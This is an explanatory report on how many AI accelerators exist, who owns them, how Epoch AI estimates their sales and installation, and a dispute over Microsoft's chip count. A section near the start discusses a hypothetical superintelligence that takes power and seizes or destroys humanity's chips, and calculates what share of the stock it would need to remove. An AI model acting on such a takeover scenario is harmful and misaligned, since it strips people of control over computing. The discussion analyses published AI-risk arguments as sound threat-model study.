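# How Many AI Chips Exist, Where They Are, and Whether Anyone Could Seize or Destroy Them All

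## What is counted and why the total matters

An AI accelerator, which people in the industry mostly just call a "chip", is a data-center chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processors (GPUs), Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon has Trainium and Huawei has Ascend. Companies have bought millions of these chips since 2022, and a few kinds of actor might one day want to destroy them all, or at least deny them to others. Whether anyone could do that depends on how many chips exist, who holds them and where they are.

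### From chip to site

The ordinary processor in a laptop or web server has between a few and a couple of hundred cores, each designed to get quickly through a long sequence of different instructions. AI models mostly need simple, repetitive arithmetic. To produce a single word of text, a computer has to multiply very large tables of numbers, which takes billions of small multiplications and additions, most of which can happen in any order. An accelerator devotes most of its silicon to thousands of simple arithmetic units that do these calculations at the same time, with fast memory close by so that the units don't have to wait for numbers.

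Nvidia's accelerators developed from graphics cards for video games and still closely resemble them. The GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can do about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, Nvidia's data-center chip of the same year. But it has 24 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and no fast direct link to other cards, so it is poorly suited to machines with thousands of processors. Counts of accelerators normally exclude gaming cards, though someone worried about what a few chips could do might want to include them.

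Accelerators are rarely used alone. A common H100 server holds eight of the chips plus two ordinary processors, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to roughly 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's newer designs wire 72 chips together in one rack. A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one task, such as training a model, and the biggest clusters have more than 100,000 chips. A site is one or more neighbouring data-center buildings with a common owner or operator, and it can hold several clusters.

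According to *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, an AI data center typically draws about twice the maximum rated power of its chips, because the servers, networking and building also use electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, would need 70 megawatts for the chips and about 140 megawatts in total.

### A common unit, and what it leaves out

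A plain count of chips misleads, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e). The conversion takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the result by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

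"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. This format is coarse, but AI companies now use it widely, both to train models and to run them. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. The choice of the H100 as the unit is arbitrary, but the chip is familiar because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

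The H100e unit is based only on a chip's rated arithmetic speed, so memory doesn't affect the count. Nvidia's H200 does the same arithmetic as the H100 and so counts as one H100e, though it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under US export limits on China, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, yet its memory is both larger and faster than the H100's. When a model writes text, the chip often spends longer fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them, so H20s are much more useful for that job than their H100e total suggests.

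H100e also leaves out networking. A thousand H100s count the same whether they are in one cluster or in 125 servers in 125 different cities, but only the cluster can easily train a large model. Chips also spend time waiting for data, for each other and for repairs, so a large training run often gets less than half of the peak arithmetic. H100e is probably the best single number available for judging how much computing capacity exists in the world, but it is a much weaker measure of what a particular set of leftover chips could do.

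### Sold, owned, used, located

The stock is every accelerator in existence on a given date, whether running, stored or idle. Shipments are the chips delivered over some period, and they add to the stock. Nobody observes the stock directly, so analysts rely on company accounts, press reports and industry estimates. These sources bear on four separate questions that people often confuse: how many chips companies have sold, who owns them, who uses them, and where they are.

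Several companies could truthfully say they have the same Nvidia chip. Nvidia may book the sale when the chip reaches a server assembler, which can be months before anyone switches it on. A neocloud (a newer, smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips) might then buy the finished server and rent it to Microsoft, which rents it to a customer of its own. The building that houses the server might be in a country where none of these companies has its headquarters.

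Sales are the best documented of the four. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are running. It doesn't explicitly subtract chips that owners have retired, and it excludes unsold inventory in the designers' own warehouses. Its cumulative total is therefore close to the stock, but not identical to it.

*AI Chip Owners*, a companion database from Epoch AI, lists a rented chip under the cloud company that rents it out. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, owned very little of the computing capacity they used, so a list of owners would barely mention either. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. It is just as easy to overestimate the capacity available to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because Google also runs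 its other products on its chips and rents many to outsiders. Legal title is even less clear, since outside investors own part of some data centers and companies borrow against others.

Public information is thinnest on where the chips are. Epoch AI does not break its ownership figures down by country, and its separate catalogue of large data centers covers only a minority of the estimated stock. Epoch's "China" category covers chips sold to companies based in mainland China. Most of these chips are probably in China, but the label does not guarantee that, nor does it imply that the Chinese government owns them. The category also excludes chips that these companies rent from data centers abroad.

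These details affect what can be done about the chips. A court can order an owner to surrender chips without knowing which building they are in, but an inspector or an air force needs to know the building.

### Who would want them gone

Governments are the most familiar candidates to seize or destroy the world's AI chips. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone, and that the world must therefore stop trying to build one. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review in the libertarian magazine Reason, they want governments to monitor powerful computers, outlaw AI research, and forbid anyone to hold more than eight top-end GPUs without oversight. They also want an international coalition to destroy data centers that defy the ban.

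Eight GPUs make up one server, so a government enforcing such a limit would have to cover university basements and small firms as well as the famous sites. But it would have legal authority, and most owners would presumably comply. It also wouldn't need to destroy any chips, because sealing or inspecting them would serve the same purpose.

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project has the narrower aim of disabling the rival's chips while keeping its own, and a year's delay may be enough. It might never have to act if its threat of sabotage were credible enough to keep the rival from racing ahead. But it has no legal authority over its targets, and it is hard to define which chips are the rival's when companies can rent capacity in third countries.

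The last candidate is a hypothetical AI system that has taken power and aims to prevent competitors. Such a system would be unlikely to want to destroy all chips, because it runs on them. It would aim to remove them from human control, which could mean seizing most of the stock and destroying only the chips it could not hold. If the argument that it would have this aim is right, it could also tolerate fewer chips outside its control than any other candidate could.

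### The argument about a rival AI

The argument comes near the end of the fifth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with support from the surrounding pages. "Superintelligence" here means an AI that far outperforms humans at practically every mental task. The steps of the argument are roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligence that developers produce with anything like today's methods would have preferences of its own, and a world of flourishing people would not be the best way to satisfy them.
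2. At least one of those preferences would be open-ended, in that a little more matter or energy would always satisfy it a little better.
3. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, so long as they stayed free and kept their computers.
4. The newcomer might be a real threat to the first, as humans alone would not be. Even if the two made peace, the first would have to share, and might end up with half of what it could have had.
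5. The first superintelligence therefore has a motive to take away humanity's more dangerous possessions, which Yudkowsky and Soares name as "the nuclear weapons and the computers."

This argument establishes only a motive; the book's next chapter covers whether the AI would have the means. The argument depends heavily on the claim about preferences, which many critics would reject. For the chip question, the step that matters is the one about humans building another AI, because it depends on hardware.

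The conclusion is also milder than the book's title, since taking away people's computers does not kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction mostly for another reason. They argue that an AI which expanded its factories without limit would make the Earth too hot to live on, or would use up the matter that people are made of. Soares had connected the rival directly to killing in an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argued that getting rid of humans looks easier than building every piece of infrastructure to withstand whatever they might create next. In a footnote, he added that it also looks much easier than watching them all closely enough to catch a secret project they were doing their best to hide.

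One can accept every numbered step and still reject the last inference. If humans need many accelerators to build a second superintelligence, an AI could remove the accelerators and leave the humans alive. It could also use the chips itself. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in the book that an AI would not wipe out the humans who run its power plants until machines could replace them. Before that point, taking the chips might be the only safe way to prevent a rival.

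Several commenters on Soares's essay raised related objections. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that killing most humans might well be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but argued that a very powerful one could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter pointed out that several AI guards for every living person would take few resources compared with the energy needed to keep that person alive. Soares replied that he had set out to explain only what an utterly indifferent AI would do, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive fell outside his argument. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about guards, because an indifferent AI would presumably also choose the option that used fewer resources.

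*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a position in between. It puts the probability of extinction at about 25 percent if misaligned AIs take over, with most of that risk coming from industrial expansion. If expansion did not kill everyone, the takeover itself, including any killing afterwards to hold on to power, would add about a 5 percent chance of extinction. These figures are openly guesses, but they suggest that someone can take the threat motive seriously and still expect it to stop well short of killing everyone.

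The strength of the chip-removal reply depends partly on how much of the stock the AI would have to remove. If S is the stock in human hands and x is the capacity needed to build a rival, both in H100e, the AI is safe only if less than x remains. It must therefore remove more than S − x, which is a share of more than 1 − x/S. With an illustrative S of 10 million, the AI has to remove more than 99 percent of the stock if a rival takes 100,000 H100e. If a rival takes only 1,000, the AI has to remove more than 99.99 percent, which means searching individual server rooms as well as big data centers. Nobody knows x, but it falls as researchers find more efficient methods, and S has been growing fast. Both trends raise the required share. However, surviving chips scattered among strangers may be far less useful than their total implies, which would lower it.

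An AI that took every accelerator but left the factories running would soon face the same problem again, because the factories would make more. "Removing the chips" therefore has to include the plants that make them and the machines inside those plants. The engineers who know how to build such plants would still be alive, which is roughly Soares's worry about leaving clever antagonists behind. But a new chip plant takes years to build and is very hard to hide, and watching for one is much less work than watching eight billion people.

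## Estimating how many chips have been sold

Nvidia publishes its data-center revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it sold, and most other makers disclose even less. Epoch AI therefore estimates sales by dividing the amount customers spent on a maker's chips by the estimated price per chip, as its *Methodology* explains. The accuracy varies by maker. The Nvidia count is probably right to within 15 or 20 percent, while an early figure for one of Amazon's chips turned out to be nearly double what it should have been.

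### Nvidia: from revenue to chips

Nvidia's accounts have a line for the data-center business and, within it, a line called "Compute", which in recent years has made up 80 to 85 percent of data-center revenue. The rest is networking, meaning the switches and cables that connect chips to each other. Epoch AI starts from the Compute figure and takes off between 1 and 5 percent for software and cloud services. It then divides the remaining money among the chip models on sale that quarter. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown by model, but its executives reveal a good deal on calls with investors. Blackwell, the generation of chips that followed the H100's, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, and in the next quarter it made up nearly 70 percent of Compute revenue. The last step is a division:

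chips sold of one model = Compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of revenue ÷ average price of the model

Much of the uncertainty comes from the price. Large customers negotiate their own terms, so the analysts rely on press reports, outside estimates and occasional remarks from executives. For the H100 and H200, they assume an average price of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, falling to $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

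Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia mostly sells the chips in racks of 72. One firm's estimate of $3.2 to $3.5 million per rack works out at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, but some of that money pays for networking, which Nvidia books separately. Other companies also assemble many of the racks, and Nvidia receives none of the money for the parts they supply. The evidence suggested a price of $35,000 to $40,000, which Epoch AI widened to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it describes as "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300, a later Blackwell chip with more memory, the range is $38,000 to $49,000.

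Because the inputs are ranges, the result is also a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each input range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results form the error range. Epoch AI estimated B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 at 541,000, with a 90 percent interval of 461,000 to 638,000.

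An interval like that covers only the uncertainties the analysts thought to include. For example, they treat sales of the L40, a cheaper data-center card, as zero, so their estimate counts any L40 revenue as H100 sales. Random sampling would not reveal this mistake.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provided a rare check on the revenue model in late 2025. He said that through October the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 6 million Blackwells, excluding China. He counted each Blackwell twice because one package holds two pieces of silicon, so the second figure amounts to 3 million packages. The revenue model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 percent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 percent too low. Those errors are small for a method that doesn't count chips directly.

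The Hopper match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, though. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the analysts fixed a bug in January 2026, found that their Hopper count now seemed to exceed Nvidia's own figure, and raised their assumed prices to bring the count back down. That was a sensible correction, but the Hopper count can no longer be used to check the model, so Blackwell is the better test.

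### A worked example

Suppose Nvidia's data-center revenue in a quarter is $108 billion. If Compute is 82 percent of that, and hardware is 97 percent of Compute, about $86 billion of the revenue comes from chips and the equipment Nvidia sells with them.

For simplicity, this estimate assumes that every chip was a B300, which counts as about 2.5 H100e, and sold for $43,000, the typical price in Epoch AI's database. The results follow, with prices 20 percent lower and higher for comparison.

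| Assumed price per chip | Chips sold | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| $34,400 | 2.50 million | 6.3 million H100e |
| $43,000 | 2.00 million | 5.0 million H100e |
| $51,600 | 1.67 million | 4.2 million H100e |

A price 20 percent lower raises the estimated chip count by 25 percent, while a price 20 percent higher cuts it by 17 percent. The top and bottom rows differ by about 830,000 chips, or 2.1 million H100e, even though the revenue is the same in both.

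A real quarter is more complicated than this, because Nvidia sells several models at once. By late October 2026 it had begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, although Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July. Rubin chips are more powerful and presumably more expensive, so if some of the revenue came from them, the number of chips would be lower and the H100e total could easily be higher.

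### Google: reading Broadcom's accounts

Until recently Google kept its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, so there were no TPU sales to report. But Google buys most of them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished products and places the orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Broadcom is publicly traded, and its income from Google is Google's spending on TPUs.

Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue as a single figure, $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. Its executives have said that custom AI chips account for 65 to 70 percent of this, or about $8 to $8.5 billion. Google and Meta were the two main customers. Meta's spending of about $987 million is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting this leaves roughly $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate that Google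 spent about $12 billion in 2025.

Next comes the price, and here the analysts have to build it from parts. They estimate what Broadcom pays for the processor silicon, the memory, the packaging that joins the two, and the circuit board and testing. Then they add Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

With a gross margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The estimated margin runs from 50 to 65 percent. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would therefore sell for between $10,000 and about $14,300, and the money that buys a million chips at the low price would buy only 700,000 at the high one. The central estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

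The analysts must also decide which TPU models Google was buying each quarter, relying heavily on conversations with industry experts. When they revised their assumptions in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but estimated total computing capacity rose by 36 percent because they now assumed that Google had switched sooner to more powerful models. An estimate of computing capacity can therefore be far off even when the chip count is nearly right.

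A rough version of the method works on recent figures too. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue as $16.7 billion for the third financial quarter of 2026. If two thirds of that came from custom chips, and 85 percent of the custom chip revenue came from TPUs, buyers spent about $9.5 billion on TPUs. At $12,000 each, that is about 790,000 TPUs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings, estimates roughly 800,000 for the quarter, though with such round assumptions, the close match is probably partly luck.

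The method is also becoming less complete, because Broadcom is no longer Google's only partner. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that the Taiwanese firm MediaTek designs some of the newer and cheaper TPUs, and that Google projects total shipments of 4.3 million in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter and, based on the growth rate Epoch AI reports, a little under 500,000 in the second. Even a million in the fourth quarter would leave Broadcom's total for the year below 3 million. Either the projection is too high or a large number of TPUs appear in other companies' accounts.

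### Amazon and the smaller makers

Amazon's Trainium is the hardest of the big chip families to count. Amazon designs it in-house and rents the chips out through its own cloud, so it reports no chip sales. The outside firms that help with the design earn too little from the work for their accounts to be much use.

For its first estimate, Epoch AI therefore used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large campuses serving Anthropic held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then assumed that these campuses held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2s. Dividing by those two shares gives a total of about 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. After weighing other evidence, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million.

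In February 2026, Amazon told investors that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". The following month, Epoch AI lowered its estimate to match. Amazon's number was well below Epoch's earlier published estimate and barely within the range its model had given.

The estimate for Trainium2 is now better supported, although "landed" could mean either delivered or running. Estimates for Amazon's other chips are still vague. Between 200,000 and a million of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips are estimated to have shipped in 2024, but this uncertainty matters less because each has only about 30 percent of the computing power of a Trainium2. Epoch AI left out the newer Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, because it found so little evidence. The one useful figure was a bank's forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 in 2025.

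Epoch AI based its Huawei figure on a comparison of other people's estimates, not a revenue model. Two research firms put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips at 700,000 and about 805,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. The department may have been counting only chips that China could make without foreign parts. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, mainly because the higher estimate came with the most detail. AMD's sales are easier to estimate. Its accounts combine AI chips with ordinary server processors, but it disclosed that AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024, and analysts can extrapolate from that figure.

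Cambricon, a fairly small Chinese company, is one of the best-documented makers because it publishes its unit sales in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, of which about 110,000 were data-center accelerators, each equivalent to about a quarter of an H100.

### The stock at the end of 2025

Epoch AI opened its database to the public on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative global sales at more than 15 million H100e. By the end of that month, the entries in its table totaled 20.7 million chips, or 18.1 million H100e. The "more than 15 million" figure was a minimum, and the TPU revision alone added about 0.8 million H100e, so the increase did not come from a burst of sales in January.

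The January table was still incomplete. Nvidia's figures ended on October 26, 2025, Google's ended a week later, AMD's fourth-quarter figures were missing, and Amazon's still included the Trainium2 estimate that was too high. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives full fourth-quarter figures in H100e: 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The last column here replaces the partial entries with these figures and uses the lower Trainium2 count.

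| Maker | Chips, January table (millions) | H100e, January table (millions) | H100e, end of 2025, completed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cambricon | not included | not included | 0.04 |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | about 20.4 |

The completed total agrees with Epoch AI's statement that the makers it covers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. The number of individual chips is also roughly 21 million, after adding the missing weeks and removing the surplus Trainium2s. The two totals are close only because millions of Blackwells, which each count as more than two H100s, happen to offset millions of older TPUs and export-grade chips, which each count as a fraction of one.

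Nvidia made two thirds of the computing capacity but only about half of the chips. Google made more than a quarter of the chips in the January table, but many of them are small ones from 2023 and 2024 that each count as a fifth of an H100.

Epoch AI says most of its uncertainty intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, while those for Nvidia's main chips are narrower, at roughly 15 to 18 percent. If every error pointed the same way, the end-2025 stock could be as low as 16 million H100e or as high as 26 million. Some errors surely cancel, so the likely range is a good deal narrower, but a few are shared across estimates. If the analysts have misjudged how much Nvidia charges for complete servers, for example, they have probably made the same mistake in every quarter.

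Sales estimates that are off by a few million H100e are accurate enough for industry forecasts, but not for confirming that someone has collected every chip. An actor that had collected 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 could not have told from sales figures whether it had them all or had several million still to find.

### Growth since then

Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025 and found that the computing capacity sold grew 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes the rush after ChatGPT's release, which made the capacity sold grow about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI puts growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, so the capacity sold doubles every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and could just reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

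These rates describe what makers add each quarter. The total stock has been growing slightly faster because it is still catching up with the surge in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which means that more than 60 percent of it had been added in that year.

Capacity can also rise when the number of chips barely changes. According to the January table, Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to 0.8 million H100e. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with two and a half times that capacity, or 2 million H100e.

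This helps us judge a much larger figure from the summer. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, an article for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, reported that more than 60 very large data centers had opened or were under construction in July 2026. Citing Epoch AI, Liang wrote that they represented about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million H100e.

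But 44 million is too high for July. To reach it from 20.4 million at the end of 2025, makers would have had to deliver 24 million H100e in six months, or 12 million a quarter. They delivered about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, and deliveries that double every nine months could not have reached 12 million a quarter by July.

Two other methods give lower estimates. The January table, with Amazon's figures corrected, implies a stock of about 12 million H100e in mid-2025, and multiplying that by 2.6 gives about 32 million for mid-2026. Starting from the stock at the end of 2025 and assuming that quarterly additions grow 2.5-fold a year gives about 33 million. The two methods share much of their data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, but both estimates are well below 44 million.

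The 12 million most likely includes unfinished buildings, while the 27 percent refers only to capacity already running. If so, the tracked sites had about 9 million H100e in operation, which is 27 percent of 33 million, and another 3 million not yet running. The best estimate of the stock in mid-2026 is therefore 32 or 33 million H100e.

By contrast, another figure from the same month is too low. The New York Times, in a passage reprinted in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*, cited Epoch AI in saying that data centers held about 20 million AI chips. That fits the end of 2025, whether counted in chips or in H100e, but makers had probably sold about 26 million by July 2026.

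If the trend has held, the stock passed 40 million H100e around the end of September 2026 and was between 45 and 50 million at the start of December. These figures are extrapolations, and they include chips that have failed or have not yet been installed.

### Outside estimates

Few outsiders count chips in a way that allows a clean comparison. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecasts in *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) that nearly 2.8 million AI servers will ship in 2026, about 30 percent more than in 2025. If chip sales follow the 2.5-fold trend, makers would sell about 33 million H100e that year, or perhaps 14 million chips. That is about five chips per server, which is plausible if some servers hold eight chips and others hold fewer.

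The growth rates fit less well. For capacity to grow 2.5-fold on 30 percent more servers, the average server would have to be nearly twice as powerful as the year before. Newer chips and more chips per server might explain that, or one of the two estimates might be off. Because outsiders can't easily see what TrendForce counts as a server, the comparison rules out only very large errors.

An older forecast is more useful because it starts from factories instead of revenue. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) was published in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It examines the two inputs that seemed most likely to limit production: TSMC's capacity for packaging chips with their memory, and the supply of that fast memory. After also allowing for better chips, Dean expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year.

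| Date | Dean's estimate or forecast (million H100e) | Sum of Epoch AI's figures (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| March 2025 | 10 | 9.3 |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20.4 |
| End of 2026 | 40 | 50 or more, if the trend holds |

The two estimates are close for March 2025, the starting point of the forecast, partly because Dean began with a much bigger stock and expected slower growth, and the totals happened to meet that year. Some of the early gap exists because Epoch AI's table covers only Nvidia and Google before 2024, and nothing before 2022. Dean also defines an H100e a little differently and ignores the weakest chips. The two agree almost exactly on new production in 2024, at about 5 million H100e. For 2025, Dean expected 11 million, while the completed table gives nearly 14 million.

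The stock of AI chips seems to have reached the level forecast for the end of 2026 about three months early. The forecast was therefore too low for hardware, though many readers had thought it aggressive.

### What the total leaves out

The count leaves out Nvidia chips sold before 2022, mainly the A100, which began shipping in June 2020 and counts as about a third of an H100. It also leaves out other makers' chips sold before 2024, except Google's, which it includes from late 2022. Gaming cards are not counted.

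Several companies that make their own accelerators don't appear at all. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, though most of them are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has put its Maia chip into some data centers and published little about it. Intel hoped to sell between 200,000 and 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. It almost certainly sold far fewer, because it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of the year. Start-ups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova are also missing, and their sales figures are mostly private.

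Epoch AI believes that all the makers it doesn't track together have less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. It admits that its research on most of them was shallow, but reasonably argues that a company selling as many chips as AMD would buy so much scarce memory and packaging that someone would notice.

Still, 10 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100e, twenty times the 100,000 H100e used earlier as an example of what a rival AI might need. Someone who removed every chip that Epoch AI has counted, and no others, could leave that much behind, not including gaming cards.

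## From chips sold to chips that still work

By early December 2026, makers had probably sold between 45 and 50 million H100e of chips, but fewer than that were running. Some were still with server makers, some were in storage waiting for a building or a power connection, and others had broken or been retired. The chips waiting to be installed made up a larger share of the stock than the broken or retired ones, and people disagree much more about how many there were.

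### Between the sale and the switch-on

Nvidia often books a sale when a server maker receives the chips, so its sales figures include chips not yet installed in customers' data centers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says installation can take weeks or months more once the hardware arrives. The stock estimates leave out Nvidia's own inventory, which was $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales.

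CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is the best-documented buyer. In early 2025 it told investors that about three months passed between buying GPUs and earning money from them. Epoch AI assumes this delay had shrunk to about five weeks by the end of the year, because CoreWeave said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the building, and because chips that cost $30,000 to $40,000 each are expensive to leave idle. On that assumption, CoreWeave owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025 and had about 497,000 running, so 4 or 5 percent were not yet running.

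Even a short delay leaves many chips idle when the stock is growing quickly, because so much of it is new. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and installation takes d years, the share not yet running is:

uninstalled share = 1 − g^(−d)

The stock grew about 2.6-fold in the past year. The table applies that rate to the mid-2026 stock of about 32.5 million H100e.

| Average delay | Share not yet running | Capacity not yet running |
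|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 9% | 3 million H100e |
| 3 months | 21% | 7 million H100e |
| 6 months | 38% | 12 million H100e |

With a three-month delay, which nobody in the industry would find scandalous, a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity would be doing nothing.

### The dispute over Microsoft

In August 2026 the Guardian reported, citing internal documents, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed. The newspaper worked on the investigation with Ed Zitron, a sharp critic of the AI industry. Some experts had projected at least twice as many chips, according to ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian account of the investigation.

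The projections estimated the number of chips from electrical capacity. Microsoft's public statements implied that it had added 5 gigawatts of data-center capacity during its AI expansion, and according to an internal presentation from 2024, it already had 5 gigawatts. If all 10 gigawatts served AI, Microsoft should have had about 6.4 million accelerators. A more cautious projection counted only 1.23 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2024 plus the 5 new gigawatts, which gives about 4 million. Both projections allow roughly 1,560 watts per chip, which is reasonable for an H100 and its share of the server.

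Microsoft called the Guardian's estimates inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions. It pointed out that it uses a wide mix of hardware, including its own chips and chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. But it didn't say which assumption was wrong. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026), it also doesn't disclose how many GPUs it has.

The weak point is probably the assumption that nearly all the new electricity went to AI chips. In September, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had about 12 gigawatts of capacity, of which only about 2 were centered on AI chips. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, treats this as proof that Microsoft had misled the public about its expansion. Whether or not it had, the Bloomberg figure explains most of the missing millions of chips. Two gigawatts would power about 1.3 million chips at 1,560 watts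 each, so the projections of 4 and 6.4 million were a poor guide to what Microsoft had bought.

Zitron also reported that the chips in the documents added up to 1.993 gigawatts. That matches Bloomberg's figure, but the two may measure different things. Zitron's total works out to only about 900 watts for each of the 2.2 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and network, and Blackwells need more than 2,000. The 1.993 gigawatts may therefore cover only the chips themselves.

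A better test is to compare the installed chips with what Microsoft bought. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounts for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and that big customers get a few percent more chips for their money than others do. Applied to Nvidia's sales outside China, that gives about 1.5 million chips by October 2025. If Microsoft then took a fifth of the roughly 10 million H100e that Nvidia sold up to mid-2026, its purchases compare with the documents like this:

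| | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought by October 2025 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia chips bought by mid-2026 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| All chips installed in mid-2026, from the documents | 2.2 | under 3 |

The number of chips purchased nearly matches the number installed, but about a third of the purchased capacity, measured in H100e, is missing from the installations. The gap could be wider. Epoch AI also says that xAI's 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 was between a seventh and a quarter of the Nvidia capacity of each of the four biggest owners. Microsoft is the largest Nvidia customer of the four, so by that comparison it could have had up to 3.9 million H100e by then, well above the roughly 2.8 million that the method used here implies.

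Most of the missing capacity is in Blackwells. ServerNews reports that Microsoft should have had about a million of them, judging by Nvidia's public statements, but had installed fewer than half. The "under 3" in the table assumes half a million Blackwells and counts every other chip as an H100, which is generous because Microsoft still runs many A100s.

If so many Blackwells are missing, other chips must make up the difference. They could include A100s bought before 2022, AMD's chips, and Microsoft's own Maia, which Epoch AI leaves out of its comparison of owners. The documents seem to define accelerators broadly. Microsoft had reportedly planned to have 1.8 million accelerators installed by the end of 2024, but the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 485,000 Nvidia Hoppers that year. The close match between 2.2 and 2.3 million is therefore partly a coincidence.

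The missing Blackwells have two plausible explanations, and both may be true. Some data centers that Microsoft runs for OpenAI may not appear in the documents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, rented from Microsoft and others. If the documents omitted a third of that, they would be missing more than half a million H100e. The rest of the missing chips could be with server makers or in storage. Microsoft's large Fairwater site in Wisconsin was not in full operation in May, and eWeek reports that its first facility reached full operation in June.

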